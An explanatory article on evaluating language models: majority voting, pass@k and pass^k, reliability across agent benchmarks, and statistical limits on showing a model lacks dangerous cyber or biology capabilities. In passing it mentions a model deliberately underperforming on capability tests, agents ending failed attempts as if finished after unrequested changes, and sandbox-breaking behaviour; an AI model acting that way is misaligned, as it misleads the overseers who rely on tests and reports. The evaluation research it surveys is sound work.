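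A majority vote can overcome scattered errors if the right answer appears often enough, but it can't overcome a false belief that leads a model to give the same wrong answer most of the time. *MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, asked each question with two different sets of documents. An error on the first set made an error on the second 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for a Gemini model. The paper attributes most errors to false beliefs, but a hard question would also produce two errors, possibly with different wrong answers.

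Adding models from other companies helps only where their mistakes differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper counts four of the six as real errors. On one of them, all four models gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors on finance questions about 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

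### The ability of a model and the ability of a system

If a model answers a question correctly in 40 percent of attempts, but the most common answer in a hundred attempts is correct 97 percent of the time, it isn't obvious which figure describes what the model can do. One reason to credit the model with the higher figure is that voting adds no outside knowledge. A large vote only identifies the answer the model gives most often. Pass@k, by contrast, relies on a checker that may use information the model doesn't have.

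A person who asks the question once still has a 60 percent chance of a wrong answer, and the hundred-vote system needs about a hundred times as much computing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that raising the temperature made single answers less accurate but made the most common answer more accurate once there were enough answers for the result to settle. The settings that give the best vote may therefore be a poor choice for anyone who asks only once.

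Combining votes from several models makes it even harder to assign the ability to one model, because together they can answer a question that each would get wrong by voting alone. Suppose two models each give the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time. The first gives wrong answer A in 45 percent of attempts and wrong answer B in 15 percent, while the second gives A in 10 percent and B in 50 percent. In a large vote, the first model alone would choose A and the second would choose B. If they contribute equally, A gets 27.5 percent of the votes, B gets 32.5 percent, and the right answer wins with 40 percent.

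Komiyama and colleagues report that, in the limit of infinitely many votes, two models scored 90.0 and 73.0 percent on the 2025 AIME separately, and 93.3 percent when their votes were weighted and combined. The gain over the better model is only one of the competition's 30 problems, and the researchers chose the weights that scored best on those same problems. In a fairer test, they chose weights for groups of three models on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one. The combination did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 cases. Ma and Zhang found that adding a weaker model's votes to a stronger model's gave no clear improvement.

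The simplest solution is to treat the voting rule as part of the configuration. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest that a model with complex software around it counts as a new model. One complete round of voting is then one attempt by the system. In the example, the model has p = 0.4 and the hundred-vote system has p = 0.97, and a claim about either can be true as long as it is clear which one is meant. A system can also vary the number of votes. Komiyama and colleagues stopped voting as soon as one answer had a convincing lead, and matched the accuracy of a fixed ten votes per problem with an average of about three.

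### Essays, code and long actions

A majority vote only works if different attempts can give the same answer. Two good essays on the same subject will almost never have the same words, so each would receive a single vote. The same is true of two working programs or two valid proofs. Holding a vote therefore requires a rule for which attempts count as the same answer.

Researchers commonly group short free-text answers by meaning, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues note. The result then also depends on the grouping method. If it puts "about 1,900" and "1,896" in different groups, it may split the votes for the right answer and let a wrong one win. For essays, the system could take a vote on their conclusions, but this would not show which essay argues best for the winning conclusion.

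Programs can be compared by running them. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve a mathematics question and compared their outputs. When at least six programs agreed on an answer that differed from the original 16-vote majority, the system switched to it. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But each of these programs only had to print one answer. A repair to a large program affects its behaviour on countless inputs, and two repairs that give the same results on a few of them may differ on others. If good tests are available, it makes more sense to check the repairs with them than to take a vote.

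Voting is also harder when a task involves actions, because actions change the situation. An agent that handles a refund request can't send the customer ten different replies and then adopt the most common one. It could instead propose many actions before each step and take the most common. The agent in Hydari and Iqbal's example looks up the order in 64 percent of attempts, and would do so almost every time with this method. But the most common next step isn't always part of the best plan, and separate votes can combine steps from incompatible plans. Another option is to run the whole task several times in separate copies of the software and vote on the final state, such as whether the customer received a refund and how much. That works only for tasks that can be copied and whose results are simple enough to compare.

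## Scoring one set of results by every criterion

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get the same request right every time, because customers can't pick the best of ten outcomes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for such work. For one task with independent attempts,

pass^k = p^k

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of an invented shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. If its success probability had been 0.61 on every task,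 its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks.

To estimate pass^k from n recorded attempts with c successes, Yao and colleagues use

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The estimator for pass@k is similar, but it uses the share of groups that contain only failures.

### Two formulas with the same name

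Papers differ in how they calculate pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) defines it as (c/n)^k, the observed success rate raised to the power k. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula from τ-bench and gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. That agent's pass^8 is 2.2 percent by the τ-bench formula and 16.8 percent by (c/n)^k.

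Ten attempts contain 45 possible groups of eight, and only one leaves out both failures, so the chance of drawing eight successes is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Like the simple estimate of pass@k, the power formula is a shortcut that keeps the chance of drawing a success at 8/10 for all eight draws.

If p really is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8 percent. But a tester who makes ten attempts with such an agent won't always see eight successes:

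| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens if p = 0.8 | Group formula | Power formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | under 2% |
| Average estimate | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The group formula is right on average, but the power formula is too high on average because an overestimate of p raises p^8 by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The difference shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the group formula gives 15.6 percent and the power formula gives 16.8 percent.

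The group formula nevertheless gives poor estimates for a single task, since with ten attempts it can only give 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent. Agarwal and colleagues interpret 2.2 percent, the score for eight successes, as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. This is too pessimistic. If all values of p were equally plausible beforehand, eight successes in ten attempts would put that chance at about 17 percent. They also ran a customer-support agent 16 times on a refund task with each of four simulated personalities. Its pass^8 ranged from 23 percent, for 14 successes, to 50 percent, for 15, so one extra success more than doubled the score.

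Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office and customer-service tasks. They chose the power formula so that pass^20 could still separate weak models. With 20 attempts, the group formula gives a task 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, while the power formula gives 0.36 to a task with 19 successes. They report a pass^20 of 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it succeeded every time on only 82 tasks, or 16.2 percent.

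The choice of formula can change which model ranks higher. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 has a higher reported pass^20 than Claude Opus 4.6 (17.6 percent versus 15.5 percent), but Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on more tasks (70 versus 68), though a difference of two tasks could easily be luck. The reported figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53 percent, is exactly the share of tasks on which it never failed. The power formula could give that result only if Opus 5 had no tasks with 17, 18 or 19 successes, which is unlikely for a model with mixed results on 160 tasks. The paper may therefore have used both formulas in the same table.

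### Three models that average 40 percent

Suppose three models each attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and each succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts. Model A always succeeds on 40 of the tasks and never on the other 60. Model B succeeds 40 percent of the time on every task, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5 percent of its attempts at a task. Model C also succeeds 40 percent of the time on every task, but it gives the same wrong answer every time it fails a given task.

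| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) | 40% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| All ten attempts succeed (pass^10) | 40% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Tasks with p above 50% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with p above 30% | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks solved by a very large majority vote | 40 | 100 | 0 |

Depending on the criterion, Model C can do 99 of these tasks, 40, or none. A programmer with good tests should prefer B or C to A, because either will usually succeed at any task within a few attempts. Someone without a checker could still use B by taking a majority vote, but voting makes C worse because C gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. Model A gains nothing from more attempts or voting, but it has the advantage of succeeding every time on any task it has done once.

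Pass^k measures the chance that a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, not the chance that it completes k different tasks. If ten requests are each picked at random from the hundred tasks, the chance that a model handles all ten is 0.4^10, or 0.01 percent. This is true even of Model A, whose pass^10 is 40 percent, because a random set of ten will almost always include some tasks it can't do. A manager who wants to know how often an agent will get through a day of varied requests without a mistake therefore needs the average success rate, while one automating a single routine task needs that task's own p.

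### How the success probability is spread

Models B and C get the same score on every criterion except the majority vote, because they have the same success probability on every task. If E stands for the average over tasks, then

average success rate = E[p]

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

share of tasks at or above a threshold τ = share of tasks with p ≥ τ

Each of these depends only on how p is spread over the tasks. The vote also depends on the probability of the most common wrong answer, which the right answer has to beat. A tester who records only successes and failures can't tell B from C, however many attempts each model makes. To calculate a vote later, the tester has to keep the actual answers.

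When k is 2, the formulas have a simple consequence:

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × average success rate

If two models have the same average success rate, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has a lower pass^2, by the same amount. For larger k the two differences are no longer equal, but spreading the tasks' success probabilities further apart around the same average still raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

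Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², which also depends only on the spread. It is 1 for Model A and 0.04 for B and C. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the average success rate.

Statisticians often describe a spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b). When a + b is small, most tasks have a p close to 0 or 1, as with Model A. When a + b is large, they all have a p close to the average, as with B and C. The criteria then have closed forms:

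pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

pass@k = 1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

share of tasks above τ = 1 − I_τ(a, b)

I_τ(a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, which any spreadsheet can calculate. In the formula for pass^k, the first fraction is the chance that the first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds. The second is the chance that another attempt at that task succeeds after one success, and so on. The fractions grow because each success is further evidence that the task is one of the model's easy ones. With the average held at 40 percent, the criteria give:

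| | a + b near 0 (Model A) | a + b = 1 | a + b = 5 | a + b very large (Models B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a second success after a first | 100% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 73.6% | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| pass^10 | 40% | 11.2% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Tasks with p above 50% | 40% | 38.4% | 31.3% | 0% |

The Beta distribution fits some real results closely. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3 percent. With that average and a + b = 0.18, the distribution predicts that the model would solve 70.7 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 45.4 percent in all 20. The actual figures were 71.0 and 45.6 percent. For Kimi-K3, which averaged 57.4 percent, a + b = 1.3 gives predictions of 94.1 and 13.7 percent, and the actual figures were 93.9 and 13.4 percent.

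A Beta distribution doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol's results. When a + b is set to match the share of tasks the model solved every time, the distribution predicts that the model would fail about 20 tasks in all 20 attempts, but it failed 67. A Beta distribution has no separate allowance for tasks that are out of reach or faulty. It is convenient for estimating one criterion from another, but a tester with enough attempts should check it against the results.

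### Rankings that change with the criterion

Several well-known models change places in the same set of tests. The last column here is the share of the 507 tasks that a model completed in all 20 attempts, which is the group formula's pass^20:

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
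| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any of the other 17 models, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 on every attempt. Astra also beat GPT-5.4 by 20 points on tasks solved on every attempt, despite having a lower average. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The contrast is more extreme for Opus 4.6, which succeeded about half as often as Kimi-K3 overall but solved just as many tasks on every attempt.

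The middle column is hard to turn into a practical benefit for this kind of work. The tasks include changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and giving employees access to software, and Li and colleagues check the resulting database with hidden tests that a real user wouldn't have. Among nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 81 percent changed some record and then ended normally, as if the agent had finished the job. In 67 percent, the software's last response also contained no explicit error. Before trying again, someone would have to find and undo any changes nobody had asked for, which 43 percent of the failures left behind.

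The conversations also varied across the 20 attempts at a task, because GPT-5.4 mini played the user and phrased its replies differently each time. A model's p in these tests therefore reflects a range of wordings. That makes the results more realistic, but the simulated user may have caused some of the failures. Two AI judges flagged about 6 percent of its messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

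*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of requests to web services, found that the criterion also determines how far apart models appear to be. Nineteen models made five attempts at each of 467 tasks. Their scores for at least one success (pass@5) ranged from 85.4 to 92.3 percent, a spread of 7 points. Their average success rates were spread over 20.5 points, and their scores for five successes out of five (pass^5) ranged from 42.2 to 86.1 percent, a spread of 44 points. GPT-5.4 mini's pass^5 was 26.3 points below its average success rate, while the leading models' were 1.8 to 3.8 points below. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, had the highest pass@5 but middling consistency.

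The paper concludes that its leaderboard mostly ranks models by consistency. This is partly because the tasks are easy. Even the weakest model solves 85 percent of them at least once in five attempts, which leaves little room for pass@5 scores to differ. The scores might differ much more on harder tasks.

Published scores for mathematics more often include a vote. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it gave three scores for the 2024 AIME. The model scored 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 percent with re-ranking, in which a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Re-ranking can only pick an answer the model has already produced, so o1 must have found the right answer to at least 93 percent of the problems at least once in its 1,000 attempts. The share of problems it would solve every time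 can't have been higher than 74 percent, since no model's pass^k exceeds its average, but the three scores aren't enough to work out how much lower it was. In Ma and Zhang's 2026 tests of open reasoning models, re-ranking that always picked the right answer when it was among the 16 attempts would have beaten the majority vote by about 9 points.

### Lost tasks and unreliable ones

A model that fails a task once may be unable to do it, or may do it unreliably. Repeated attempts help to show which. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent built on GPT-4o could reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code. In three runs over the 45 hardest test tasks, the agent solved 14 at least once and only four every time. The paper suggests running the agent several times and choosing the best output. That could help with some of the ten tasks it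 solved inconsistently, if the user could recognise a correct result.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed a much larger set of results, in which 22 models made three attempts at each of 108 tasks with everyday and professional software. Of the 2,286 pairings of a model and a task with complete results, 12.5 percent succeeded every time, 65.0 percent failed every time and 22.5 percent were mixed. The score is therefore 12.5 percent if all three attempts must succeed, 23.4 percent if at least two must, and 35.0 percent if one is enough. Scoring by the average success rate gives 23.6 percent. If every pairing had that same chance of success on each attempt, 55 percent would have succeeded at least once and about 1 percent every time.

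Lee calls the failures in the mixed group reliability failures because the same model succeeded at the task on another attempt. This treats one success in three attempts as proof of capability, the same generous standard as pass@k. More than half of the mixed pairings had just one success, and some of those models may have had only a small chance of repeating it.

To explain these failures, Lee identified the tools that most successful attempts at each task had used, and measured how closely every attempt kept to that set. Within the mixed group, successful attempts kept to it slightly more closely than failed ones. There was no detectable difference in the first half of an attempt, and one unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee estimates that checking attempts when they are three quarters finished, and restarting the third that had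 strayed furthest from the usual tools, would raise the success rate of the restarted attempts by 8.8 percentage points. Lee argues that straying causes the failures. But an agent that has already made some other mistake may use unusual tools to repair it, which would also fit with the difference appearing late. Restarting could help in either case, provided the agent hasn't yet done anything hard to undo.

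Lia and Roy Dipta added ordinary problems to an agent's surroundings and used repeated attempts to test whether it lost capability or reliability. They count a task as a loss of capability if the model no longer solves it in any of four attempts, and as a loss of reliability if it still solves it in some but not all. All 13 models that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.5 percent of single attempts without the added problems, but with all of them present it solved only 44.0 percent of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It also became less consistent, as the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from 9 to 27 percentage points.

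Four attempts are too few to be sure that a model can no longer complete a task. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all four 41 percent of the time, so some of the losses of capability are probably tasks that the model still completes occasionally. More attempts would move those tasks from one category to the other without any change in the model.

Estimates of how many tasks a model does unreliably can be unstable too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated its tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet in two rounds with the same configuration. In one round, the results varied on 25.3 percent of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, the results varied on 46 percent.

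The accuracy of newer models has improved much faster than their reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability. However, besides repeated success, their overall reliability score includes how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and how well its stated confidence predicts whether it will succeed.

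## Showing that a model cannot do a task

Safety researchers often need evidence that a model cannot do something, such as break into a well-defended computer system or help design a biological weapon. Missing a success threshold is not enough evidence, because a model that breaks into a system in 60 percent of attempts misses an 80 percent threshold but can still break in.

### Between "can" and "cannot"

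Kolstad described the same problem in the 1992 adult literacy survey. The survey's 80 percent response probability suited claims about what adults can do, but many users of the results wanted to know what adults can't do. Kolstad argued that answering that might require a low threshold, such as 20 percent, because people who fall below it have very little chance of success.

On the easiest of the survey's five task levels, 20 percent of adults had less than an 80 percent chance of success, but only 5 percent had less than a 20 percent chance. The 15 percent in between could sometimes do the tasks but had not mastered them. The 5 percent figure is close to the share of adults who didn't answer a single prose task correctly, which was 4 percent, or 8.2 million people.

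The two thresholds reflect different assumptions about which error is worse. The 80 percent threshold is right when a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, and the 20 percent threshold is right when the reverse is true. For dangerous capabilities, a false negative may be worse by a much larger factor. If wrongly declaring a model harmless is a thousand times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous, the threshold for "cannot" is about 0.1 percent.

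### What a run of failures shows

When a model fails every attempt at a task, its observed success rate is zero, but its success probability p may not be. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, this is very close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The last column of the table shows the probability that a model with p at the upper bound would succeed at least once in 100 more attempts.

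| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts, if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 4 | 53% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Showing that p is below Kolstad's 20 percent therefore takes 14 failures in a row, so ten are too few. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes a success rate below the bound for 128 failures as effectively a zero-probability event, but a model just under that bound would probably succeed at least once in 100 more attempts.

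The bound is the highest plausible value of p, not the most likely one, and p may be zero. If the checker rejects half of all correct solutions, the true upper bound is twice as high.

Combining failures on several tasks gives an upper limit only on the average success probability across them. GPT-5 failed 1,000 extra times on ten unsolved FrontierMath problems, which puts its average success probability on them below about 0.3 percent. The 100 failures on any one problem are still consistent with a success probability as high as 3 percent.

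### Rare successes at scale

A success probability that is negligible in a test can matter when millions of people use a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers. In 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 = 99.3 percent

Failures alone can't realistically rule out such rare events. To show with 95 percent confidence that 50,000 attempts have at most a 5 percent chance of producing even one dangerous answer, a developer would need about 2.9 million failures in a row, which is 58 times the number of attempts in question.

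*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each failure by measuring how close it came to a success. A model that refuses a request still has a small probability of answering it. If the researchers specify a harmful answer in advance, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write it. They call this the query's elicitation probability.

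The riskiest query in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small set. The researchers found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ (about 1 in 32,000) among 10,000 queries and 10⁻³·⁴ (about 1 in 2,400) among 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends it.

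To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

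But some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one query would produce the harmful answer if the model answered each query once. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce that answer. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

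Calculating the probability of one exact sentence misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key word. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would produce an answer with the key word more than half the time.

This approach is harder to apply to long tasks. A cyberattack can succeed in too many ways to list, so testers cannot write down the successful text in advance and calculate its probability. They would have to sample complete attempts, and if every attempt at every task failed, they would have nothing to extrapolate from. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate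 the forecasts are under such changes.

### Failure under one configuration

Even a very low upper bound on p applies only to the configuration that produced the failures. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can change the result completely. Sun and colleagues' model failed 12,800 times in a row, but solved every puzzle after further training. Changes that leave the model's parameters unchanged can also have large effects, as a different harness did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

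Anthropic measured a similar effect in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with and without safeguards. A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes with it. One test asked Mythos 5.1 to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and to design better ones. In the basic version, the model had a million tokens and two hours of tool running time. It did better on every measure in another version, which gave it two million tokens, 24 hours and eight scored reports on earlier attempts by an older model. Because tokens, time and examples all changed, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

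*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the biology results, suggests that the basic version probably still gave the model too few resources. A million tokens cost about $50, while the human participants spent two to three hours on the task, and specialists of this kind earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The review estimates that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and recommends that Anthropic show how the score changes with more compute. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, a failure is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

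Refusals are another problem, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. However, this version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it had worse scientific judgment than the final model, so removing the safeguards may not produce the most capable version. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests of several versions of an OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards and others with the same safeguards as the public product. Tests without safeguards are better evidence of what the model can do, while tests with the public safeguards are better evidence of what an ordinary user can get it to do.

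Testers can also search for prompts that produce a dangerous behaviour, or train the model to show it. Jones and colleagues note that the search may find a behaviour so rare that it would never occur in practice, or miss a common one because testers looked in the wrong place. A model could also underperform deliberately, and a count of its failures would not distinguish this from a lack of ability.

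### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Developers' safety frameworks define dangerous capabilities in words, and testers have to decide which results would meet the definition. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

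On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It hadn't concluded that Astra could do these things, but it tightened security, monitored the model's actions whenever it was used as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. A model in Kolstad's middle group, neither clearly able nor clearly unable, gets some of the same precautions as one that is clearly able.

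Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the V8 browser engine. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

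*Path to Astra* doesn't state how many attempts these attacks took, or what success rate the company required. This omission matters less for a claim that the model can do something than for a claim that it can't, because a working attack is dangerous however many failures came before it. But successful attacks on two targets don't by themselves show that the model can break into "many" systems, so the conclusion also relied on the experts' judgment.

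Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The system card sets benchmarks for "notable" capability on five automated tests:

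| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | At least the experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade safety screening (CB-1) | All five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design (CB-2) | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above the benchmark |
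| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | Average above that of a standard protein model | Above the benchmark |

Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts at the RNA test, and the benchmarks use the average. A higher benchmark requires that average to beat the best human participant. On the prediction part, the average was above the 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best participant. If Anthropic had counted one success in eight attempts as a pass, as safety testers often do, Mythos 5.1 would have met the higher benchmark for prediction. An average is a strange choice for ruling out a danger, because an attacker could also make eight attempts, although they would need a way to tell which one was best.

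In the DNA test, a pathogen counts if the model succeeds with it once. The model must succeed with all ten pathogens to raise even a low level of concern, although an attacker would need only one. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. The automatic grading may reject some valid designs and accept some that wouldn't produce a working virus.

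Mythos 5.1 met the main benchmark on both automated tests designed for the CB-2 threshold, so the tests did not show that it was below CB-2. Anthropic regards success on these tests as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient, and it relied mainly on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts time and filled gaps in fields close to their own. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, gave overconfident estimates and failed to challenge weak plans. Better prompts and harnesses helped with some of these faults, but the model still lacked new ideas.

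An argument from known weaknesses can be more convincing than a run of failures because it explains why the model fails, but it depends on whether the experts found the right weaknesses and tried hard enough to overcome them. The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons, with ratings ranging from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist. The review also criticises Anthropic for not asking an outside organisation to check this judgment.

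Anthropic restricted access to the model's more advanced biology skills instead of setting a numerical margin below the CB-2 threshold. Its framework required this restriction only for models above the threshold. According to *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the policy has focused less on ruling capabilities in or out since February 2026 and more on assessing overall risk.

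OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. Some of the biology tests outside these two sets are exploratory. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model estimates whether each of 21 unpublished experiments supported a hypothesis. With so few experiments, only a large change in ability would be easy to see.

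Companies' conclusions are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. A model can be very good at one part of a cyberattack and still fall short of a threshold that requires all of it. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was below its higher cyber threshold, which requires a model to run complete attacks by itself, develop new methods and adapt to stay in the system. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the same model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published security flaws.

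### Whether the tests would catch a sudden step

Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that such tests may not predict a sudden change. Each new model does slightly better than the last, and each time the developer decides it is still below the threshold. At some point, he argues, someone will find a way around the faults that make these models fail. He also asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but it isn't clear how many days would have counted as crossing the threshold.

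A sudden jump in success on a long task could come from better performance on each part. If an attack takes ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the attack in about 0.1 percent of attempts, and a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it in 35 percent. A test that counted only complete attacks would probably have given no warning of the jump.

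Testing each step separately would have shown the improvement much earlier. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes something similar for biology, with warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to weapons development. This works only if the testers know what those obstacles are, and it would miss improvements from a new tool or harness after the model's release. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't solve this problem either, because they predict what one model will do with more queries, not what the next model will be able to do.

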